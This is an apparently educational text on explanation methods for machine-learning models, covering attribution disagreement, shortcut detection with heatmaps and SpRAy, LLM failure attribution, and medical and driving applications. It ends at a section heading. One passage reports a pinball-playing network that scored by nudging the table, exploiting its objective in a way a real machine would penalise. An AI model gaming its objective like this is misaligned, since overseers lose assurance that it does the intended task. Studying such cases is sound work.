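Averaging importance scores across models suits a scientist who wants to know which variables tend to be important for this kind of model. It is less suitable for an applicant rejected by one model, since the average may not describe that model at all. For the applicant, the faithful explanation is the one from the model that made the decision, with a warning that the explanation might differ for a retrained model.

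Several of the paper's other results need more assumptions than the main theorem. One formula predicts that gradient boosting will make the dominant variable of a correlated pair look 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes, among other things, that a variable's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. The result that averaging across models produces exact ties assumes that the variables are interchangeable and that each is dominant in the same number of models. Conditional SHAP is still unstable if the two variables have equal effects and play the same causal role.

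### When methods disagree

Several methods applied to the same decision will often produce different rankings of the input variables. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues measured this in 2022, using six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

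Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods measure different things. Their reply works for the network that returns the larger of two numbers. At (3, 1), sensitivity analysis gives (1, 0), occlusion gives (2, 0) and Shapley values give (2.5, 0.5), and each result is correct for what its method measures.

Some disagreements between importance scores come from a flawed method or sampling noise rather than from a difference in the question being addressed. Guided backpropagation's scores hardly depend on the network's weights, and two runs of Kernel SHAP can disagree because of sampling noise alone. Before treating a disagreement as legitimate, the user should check that each method passes the basic tests, that the sampling error is small, and that the target score and baseline are the same. If the rankings still differ, the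 user has to decide which question to ask, because averaging the rankings would not answer any of them.

Agreement between methods does not prove that an interpretation is correct either. In the sensor example, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the suppressor a score of −2. A researcher who took this agreement as confirmation would wrongly conclude that the second sensor contains evidence about the signal.

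## Finding models that are right for the wrong reasons

Relevance scores describe what a model relies on, so an engineer can use them to look for shortcuts. The search has six steps:

1. Compute heatmaps for many examples of a class, including training examples, since that is where the model learned any shortcut.
2. Group similar heatmaps and look at a few from each group.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cue the model is using.
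4. Edit the inputs. Remove the cue from examples that have it, add it to examples that don't, and record how the output changes.
5. If the cue matters more than it should, repair the data or the model.
6. Measure again, using both the edited inputs and new heatmaps.

The first three steps produce only a suspicion. Step 4 tests that suspicion by running the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the heatmaps were faithful.

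### Two classifiers with similar accuracy

The standard example of a model that is right for the wrong reasons is a classifier that used a copyright tag to recognize horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes an image's local patterns in a long list of numbers and applies a linear formula to it.

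Average precision is high if a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the network's average precision was clearly better, at 72.12 percent against the other classifier's 59.99 percent. For horses, the two were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45 percent.

Heatmaps computed with LRP showed that the two classifiers used different evidence. In one photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse images had such a tag, but nobody noticed until the benchmark had been in use for years.

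To measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

The ratio μ is the average positive relevance outside the box divided by the average inside it. If the box covers a fraction b of the image, the share of positive relevance outside it is μ(1 − b) / (μ(1 − b) + b). For a box covering 40 percent of the image, 60 percent of the positive relevance is outside when μ is 1, and 23 percent when μ is 0.2.

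The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognized largely by the water and the sky. A high ratio is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether the relevance fell on a copyright tag or on water, and any sky inside the box around a climbing aeroplane counts as part of the object. For horses, the average heatmap was more informative. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated in the bottom-left corner, and the network's was near the center.

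In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

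These edits show that the tag could decide the answer, but they involve only a few images. The tag also can't explain all of the classifier's success, since about four-fifths of the horse images had no tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles to recognize horses.

Bach and colleagues suggest choosing a different model or extending the data so that the artefact no longer helps, but they did not test a repair. One could crop the tags out, or paste them onto photographs of other objects until they no longer predict "horse". The retrained classifier would need new heatmaps as well as a new accuracy figure, because it might rely more on the hurdles.

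Text classifiers can differ in the same way. Montavon and colleagues describe a 2016 comparison by Arras and others of two models that sorted newsgroup posts by topic with similar test errors. One was a convolutional network that received words as embeddings, and the other was a linear support vector machine that received only word counts. The network assigned most of the relevance to a few keywords, whereas the support vector machine relied on regularities in the word counts. This difference doesn't prove that either model was wrong, but it suggests what to test next, such as whether the support vector machine still works on posts of a different length or style.

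### Grouping the heatmaps

Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated the grouping with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The researchers used 20 × 20 cells, and sizes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
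3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to find out how many groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

Step 4 uses a matrix W that contains 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and 0 for every other pair, and a diagonal matrix D that contains each heatmap's number of links. From these the method computes the eigenvalues of

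L = D^(−1/2) (D − W) D^(−1/2).

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps, A to D, have links only between A and B and between C and D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a link between B and C changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump between consecutive eigenvalues, called the eigengap, still comes after the second, so the two groups can be recognized.

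Using SpRAy, the researchers found that the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses in four ways. One group of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same analysis of the network's heatmaps produced only one main group. Analyzing the photographs themselves also produced only one, so clustering the images alone would not have exposed the tag.

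SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the more trustworthy of the two. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

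The method compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best for a cue that stays in one place. The heatmaps highlighting the tag probably formed two groups because the tag's position differed between portrait and landscape photographs. Heatmaps for a cue that could appear anywhere might not form a group.

Someone also has to decide whether a discovered strategy is a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game extremely well and found that its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. This is a sensible way to win the video game, but a real pinball machine would probably register a tilt and end the turn.

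### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The main objection to this approach is that people may recognize a shortcut in a heatmap only if they already know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of the training images.

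They then checked that the models used the cue by applying the editing test from the horse example to a whole data set. They took images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class that went with it. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85 percent switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10 percent did for every cue and class.

To compare heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays, where the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag:

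| Method | Spurious model and ideal heatmap, tag present | Spurious and normal model, tag absent | Normal model and ideal heatmap, tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column of results shows that the heatmaps can help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already suspects. However, the last column shows that the heatmaps also highlighted the tag to some extent when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is not enough to conclude that a model relies on it without an editing test. Guided backpropagation looks best in the first column, but it also produced the most false alarms, as expected, because its heatmaps hardly depend on the network's weights.

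The middle column represents a user who has no tagged images and can only look for something odd in ordinary ones. A high value means the spurious model's heatmaps look normal. The similarity was weak for three of the methods, so the heatmaps did differ, but a user could not have known that a tag was the reason. With the blurred background, all the methods had difficulty even when the cue was known.

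Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and used a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names in advance.

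Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the heatmaps even if people can't see it. They also criticized the similarity measure, which gave pure noise a score of 0.965 and a perfect explanation a score of 1 in a test with artificial heatmaps.

They instead trained a detector, a second classifier that predicts from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a spurious cue. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that used the cue and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was between 72 and 83 percent on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98.7 percent on another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.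 On the second collection, it was almost as accurate for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, although a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's heatmaps. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can find an unknown shortcut, because it learned from 70 models with the same cue, and anyone able to produce those models would already know the shortcut. A more convincing test would train the detector on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognizes a model that relies on noise.

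The aeroplane example answers the objection better, even though it came three years earlier. The shortcut arose by accident in a real network, and SpRAy found it after people had missed it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or cluster their results. But we can't infer from one success how many shortcuts the method misses, and the conditions were favorable because the aeroplane images contained the cue, always at the border. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. Testing the model on data from another source is still worthwhile, because an accidental cue is less likely to be present there.

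### Failures of language models

One can also start from a wrong answer and ask which parts of the input led to it. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues did this for language models on four standard benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for long tasks carried out by agents, MATH, and EvalPlus for programming. Their target score was the contrast between the wrong token and its correction, measured in logits (the raw scores for possible next tokens):

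Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(correct alternative)

They used AttnLRP to divide Δ among the input tokens. A positive score means the token favored the error, and a negative score means it favored the alternative.

The researchers accepted a pair of tokens only if substituting the alternative corrected the answer and Δ was greater than 1, meaning the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. Most failures yielded no such pair. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of all failures because they could not find a suitable alternative token.

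Among 57 of the remaining failures, from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone suggested a cause for 34, or 60 percent. Those 34 are a far smaller share of all failures. For the other 23, the researchers traced how relevance moved between layers, which helped in some cases but left many of the MATH failures unexplained.

In the most common pattern, a model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. In one example, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters soon wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction was a reason not to write one, so it should have had a clearly negative score, as it did in a larger model of the same family, but in the smaller model it did not.

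Heatmaps helped less with arithmetic. In one MATH problem, the model correctly began the value of 1.0175^20 with 1.4, but then preferred 0 to 1 as the next digit. The input contained all the necessary numbers, so the error was presumably in the calculation, and input relevance scores cannot show where a calculation went wrong. The method also explains only one token at a time, so it is poorly suited to errors that build up over several steps.

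Two annotators judged whether each heatmap "explained" a failure. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed in only 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterward they agreed on 88 percent of a set of programming failures. A more objective test on 60 failures masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another to see whether the model would abandon its wrong token. With AttnLRP it always did, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens. With plain gradients it did in 97 percent of cases, after an average of 3.7. A model that abandons one wrong token may still give a wrong answer.

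Tan and colleagues also used the scores to check whether larger models avoid these errors for the right reasons. When a larger model corrected a smaller one's mistake on IFEval, the instruction's tokens had negative scores, as they should. When it did not correct the mistake, the scores hardly changed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a corrected error means Δ has fallen, and scores that divide up Δ would tend to fall with it. A more direct test would be to delete the instruction about commas and see whether the larger model starts using them again.

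## Medicine: what heatmaps have shown and how clinicians use them

People use relevance scores in medicine to check a model before a hospital adopts it, to support the diagnosis of a single patient, and to learn about a disease from a model that predicts it well. Heatmaps have been most useful for checking models. Controlled studies have seldom found that heatmaps help doctors notice when a model's diagnosis is wrong.

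### COVID-19 models that recognized the data source

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such models learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online material, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to predict COVID-19.

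The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Heatmaps suggested that this was because the networks relied only partly on the lungs. The heatmaps also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. Arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart also had high scores.

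DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. Giving a negative X-ray the side marker of a positive one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because the two sources positioned patients differently.

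The loss of accuracy in Spain had already revealed a problem, and the heatmaps mainly helped the researchers decide what to test. But a test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a model could use these cues and stay accurate at a new hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared, but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the models relied on patient positioning, which differed in a similar way in the Spanish data.

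According to Imaging Technology News, several hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, although it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

Some shortcuts are properties of the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect particular shortcuts in a data set. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, the networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays, which a heatmap would probably not have revealed. They detected no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. When the networks find no shortcut, that rules out only the kinds they can detect.

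### Does the heatmap find the disease?

Researchers also commonly check whether the heatmap highlights the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and others, 2022) compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others outlined it independently to measure human performance.

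Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, though, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24 percent lower than the radiologists', and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29 percent less often. It did worst on small or irregular findings, but its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two of the ten findings. Accurate models could still produce poor heatmaps. The networks recognized support devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but the highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 36 percent of cases.

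Like the pointing game, this benchmark measures plausibility, so a miss may be due to either the explanation or the model.

Newer studies have applied similar checks to language models that also process images. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, worked with three doctors to create about 28,000 questions, each about a marked region of a medical image. In all eight medical models they tested, attention matched the marked regions less closely in medical images than in ordinary photographs. A general-purpose model had the same difficulty.

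Attention weights are a poor measure of relevance, so this alone does not prove that the models used the wrong regions. But Liu and colleagues also suppressed the models' attention outside the regions where their most visually sensitive parts focused. This improved the answers on six benchmarks without any retraining, which makes it more likely that misplaced attention caused some of the errors.

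### The mammography audit

Dense breast tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumors do. If heatmaps are also worse in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable explanations. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested whether heatmaps are worse in dense breasts, using 1,345 views in which radiologists had outlined cancers. Each view is an X-ray of one breast from one direction. Of these, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 did not.

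Jaheen trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and occlusion with a blurred window. The prediction explained for each view came from a network that had not been trained on that patient's images.

A heatmap scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 millimeters of the cancer. The second measure, called energy lift, compares the lesion with the rest of the breast:

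energy lift = log2( average relevance per pixel in the lesion / average relevance per pixel elsewhere in the breast )

A uniform heatmap has an energy lift of 0. If a lesion covers 2 percent of the breast and receives 4 percent of the relevance, the ratio of relevance to area is 2 and the lift is about 1 bit. Each additional bit doubles that ratio.

Grad-CAM's peak hit 44 percent of the lesions in dense breasts and 58 percent of the others. Chance cannot explain the difference, since a randomly placed peak would hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The other two methods also did worse in dense breasts:

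| Method | Gap in hits per 100 cancers | After adjusting for case mix | Gap in energy lift (bits) | After adjusting for case mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Case mix means the kinds of lesions and images in each group. In dense breasts, 58.7 percent of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8 percent in non-dense breasts. Calcifications had an energy lift 1.81 bits lower than solid masses, so this difference of 27 percentage points would produce a gap of about half a bit even if density itself had no effect. Adjusting for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and a few other factors removed 81 percent of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for integrated gradients, and about half of it for occlusion.

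Occlusion's remaining gap of 0.56 bits was statistically significant in the main analysis, but it came largely from EfficientNet, where the gap was 1.19 bits, compared with 0.07 for ResNet-50. The main analysis assumed that case mix affects all three methods equally, and a statistical test favored dropping this assumption. Without it, the remaining gaps were about 0.2 bits for every method, and none was significant. The remaining gaps in hits were not significant either, once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

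Adjusting for lesion type may remove too much of the gap. Dense tissue hides masses more easily than it hides calcifications, so density may partly determine which cancers radiologists find. Jaheen therefore ran another analysis that adjusted only for factors density could not have caused, such as breast size. Grad-CAM's gap was then 0.51 bits, or 63 percent of the unadjusted gap. The true effect of density on the heatmaps probably lies between the two results.

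Jaheen also used several controls to find out whether the images, the explanation methods or the classifiers were responsible:

- **A filter that marks small bright spots**, without using a classifier, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts. The lesions there do stand out less, but the gaps for all three explanation methods were larger than this, significantly so for occlusion.
- **Networks with random weights** showed no density gap. Jaheen tested this for Grad-CAM on all three networks and for integrated gradients on ResNet-50. The gap therefore depends on what the classifiers learned.
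- **Filling in the lesion with surrounding tissue** lowered the malignancy score less in dense breasts than in others, even after subtracting the effect of filling in other regions and adjusting for case mix.

The third control suggests that the heatmaps were partly right. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so a faithful heatmap should assign it less relevance. They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 compared with 0.820. A better explanation method would not fix this part of the problem.

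Adjusted figures help find the cause, but patients with dense breasts still get worse heatmaps. The study used old film mammograms in which a radiologist had found every lesion, so the data did not include cancers that dense tissue hides completely. The results therefore do not show how heatmaps would perform in screening.

### When the model is wrong

A diagnostic heatmap should help the doctor decide whether to trust the model's output. Sarah Jabbour and others tested whether heatmaps do this in a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, which could be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

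The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 percent. They then saw six cases with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia.

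The following table adds the trial's reported changes to the baseline. The last row comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons, discussed below.

| Clinicians and model | Accuracy without AI | With AI | With AI and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 clinicians, accurate model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 457 clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, accurate model | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

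With the biased model, clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than when they worked alone. With heatmaps added, they were still 9.1 points less accurate, even though the heatmaps showed them the irrelevant cue. The improvement of about 2 points could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in an argument that explanations can be counterproductive, but the trial gives no reason to think the heatmaps caused it.

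These figures also suggest how much bias a hospital could tolerate. AI without heatmaps gained 2.9 points when the model was accurate and lost 11.3 when it was biased, so it would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of cases had biased predictions. With heatmaps, the limit would be about a third. These limits are rough because the uncertainty is large and the researchers designed the biases to be strong.

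In smaller studies, too, heatmaps do little to protect against a model's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, covers 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong, and two of the six found a benefit. Most studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

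Several of the better studies in the review separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's answer:

- The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with its prediction, and with its prediction plus SmoothGrad heatmaps. The prediction raised their accuracy significantly, but the heatmaps did not raise it further. Of the decisions that doctors changed after seeing the explanations, 31 percent changed in the wrong direction.
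- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detail to the explanation reduced accuracy compared with the simplest version. It had no effect on trust.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses. This was the only real-time deployment among the studies with a low risk of bias.

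An experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions helps explain these results. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a poor heatmap algorithm cannot have been the reason. In another study, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to the heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

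Some studies do report large benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they took about 25 percent less time. But they had already seen the images when they read them with heatmaps, and the study had no condition in which they saw the model's answer without a heatmap. Familiarity with the images or access to the model's answer could account for some or all of the improvement.

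*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* used a better comparison, in which all participants first diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces without help. One group then saw the AI's predictions, and the other also saw heatmaps and relevance scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, particularly when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

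### What doctors think of the heatmaps

Heatmaps may not be the kind of explanation doctors want. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated heatmaps 2.73 for understandability, lower than no explanation (3.24). A box around the finding together with a written report scored 4.18.

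Across all formats, 50 percent of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the box and report, 32 percent of diagnoses were false and 20 percent were partly false. Wagner and Schlippe used only one correct and one incorrect case for each format, so some formats may have had harder cases. The box and report also describe the disease more than the model's reasons, so their high ratings are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

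Radiologists were even more critical in a study of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network that distinguished diseased from healthy muscle in MRI scans with about 95 percent accuracy. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience then judged its heatmaps for five scans. None agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

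Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps reflected the network. They blurred the highest-scoring pixels first, then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring pixels first, and compared the predicted probabilities. The average difference was about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the order had practically no effect. The radiologists had rejected an accurate model after seeing heatmaps that hardly described it. They may still have been right to distrust it, because an accurate model can rely on a shortcut, but these heatmaps were poor evidence of whether this one did.

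### The objection about single patients

Ghassemi and others argued in 2021 that explanations such as heatmaps give false reassurance about a model's decisions for individual patients. For example, if a heatmap highlights a shadow in the left lung on a chest X-ray, the doctor learns that the region affected the pneumonia score, but not whether the model responded to the shadow's shape, its brightness or a tube lying across it. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia can then assume a sensible reason that the model never used.

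Later experiments mostly support the objection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, but have not necessarily helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

One reply is that hospitals need explanations because accuracy tests miss some faults. DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals, and their COVID-19 study is a good argument for this. But they examined many X-rays, formed hypotheses and tested those hypotheses by editing the images. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes cannot do this, so one can accept their argument and still think the heatmap should not appear next to the diagnosis.

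Others reply that the effect depends on the type of explanation and who uses it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that marked features of the image than with explanations based on general prototypes. It also cites a finding by Gaube and others that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

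Neither finding fully answers the objection. Prinster's result, as described, compares two kinds of explanation and does not show that either is better than none. Inexperienced users may also be harmed most when the model is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites experiments on skin disease in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, whereas experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

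A more promising approach is to change what the doctor sees. In the systematic review, the two studies that found a safety benefit did not rely on an ordinary heatmap. One, with 10 clinicians, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other, with 16, showed similar earlier cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. Both formats may have helped because they require the doctor to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area, but the studies are too small to be conclusive.

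*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favors helping users verify a model's answer over explaining it. For example, a box around a suspected nodule lets a radiologist check whether there is a nodule, even if the box doesn't show how the model reached its answer. This seems a better default for individual patients. A hospital that wants to show heatmaps should first compare showing them with showing the AI's answer alone, and include enough cases that the model gets wrong.

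### Learning from a model that sees more than the radiologist

A model can sometimes detect a change that doctors have not noticed, and doctors can then use relevance scores to decide where to look for it. In *AI-Based Detection of Temporal Changes in MR-Linac Images*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 761 men receiving radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The treatment machine includes an MRI scanner, so each man was scanned at every session, usually about two days apart. Doctors normally use these rather blurry scans only to aim the radiation.

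Park and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two scans of the same patient came first. It was right 95 percent of the time when the scans came from the first and last treatment sessions, compared with 82 percent for a radiologist with more than 15 years of experience. This suggests that the scans contained changes the radiologist missed.

Heatmaps from a modified version of Grad-CAM highlighted the bladder, the prostate and the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis. To check these regions, the researchers hid the prostate and bladder, and the network's performance dropped significantly. When they gave it only the outlines of the organs, without the image inside, it still ordered the first and last sessions correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Direct measurements showed that the prostate had grown and darkened over the treatment, while the bladder had shrunk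 and darkened. The radiologist had independently named the prostate's darkening and enlargement as signs of a later scan.

The checks were necessary because the heatmaps alone would have been misleading. They peaked most often in the bladder (21 percent of cases) and the pubic symphysis (19 percent), but the tests with hidden and isolated organs indicated that the prostate mattered most. Park and colleagues did not measure the pubic symphysis, but they cite earlier reports of bone changes there after radiotherapy, so its role is a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis.

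It is also uncertain how much of the change radiation caused. To test this, the researchers used pairs of scans taken before any radiation, one from planning and one from the first session. The network ordered only 40 percent of these pairs correctly, which they took as support for an effect of radiation. But guessing would give 50 percent, and the confidence interval of 34 to 45 percent is below that. The network tended to put these scans in the wrong order, so at least one of the features it uses must also change without radiation. Bladder size is an obvious candidate, since it depends on how full the bladder is. Scanning untreated patients at the same intervals would help separate the effects of radiation from ordinary variation.

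## Self-driving cars: which parts of the scene steer the car

Montavon and colleagues name driving as the other application in which a model must be known to rely on the correct features. In an end-to-end driving model, a single network turns camera images into a steering command or a planned path, so engineers have no separate lane or pedestrian detector to check. Many of these models learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded drives.

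*TuringPAI* (XPeng's Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes a current driving model. Twelve times a second, the model receives four consecutive frames from each of seven cameras and outputs a path of 72 points covering the next six seconds.

A planned path has no class score, so the user has to choose which quantity to explain. The choice matters because a pedestrian waiting at a crossing may have a large effect on how far the car plans to travel and none on how far it plans to move sideways. Even a single steering value can be hard to explain. Zero usually means straight ahead, and a model may output zero because strong reasons to steer left and right cancel. Scores that add up to the output then sum to zero, even though some inputs had large effects.

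The relevance is also divided among several cameras and moments, and often among non-image inputs such as the car's speed, which a heatmap drawn over the images leaves out. Finally, a driving model's output affects its later inputs. If the car drifts toward the curb, the next frames may show a view that no careful human driver ever recorded.

### NVIDIA's steering network

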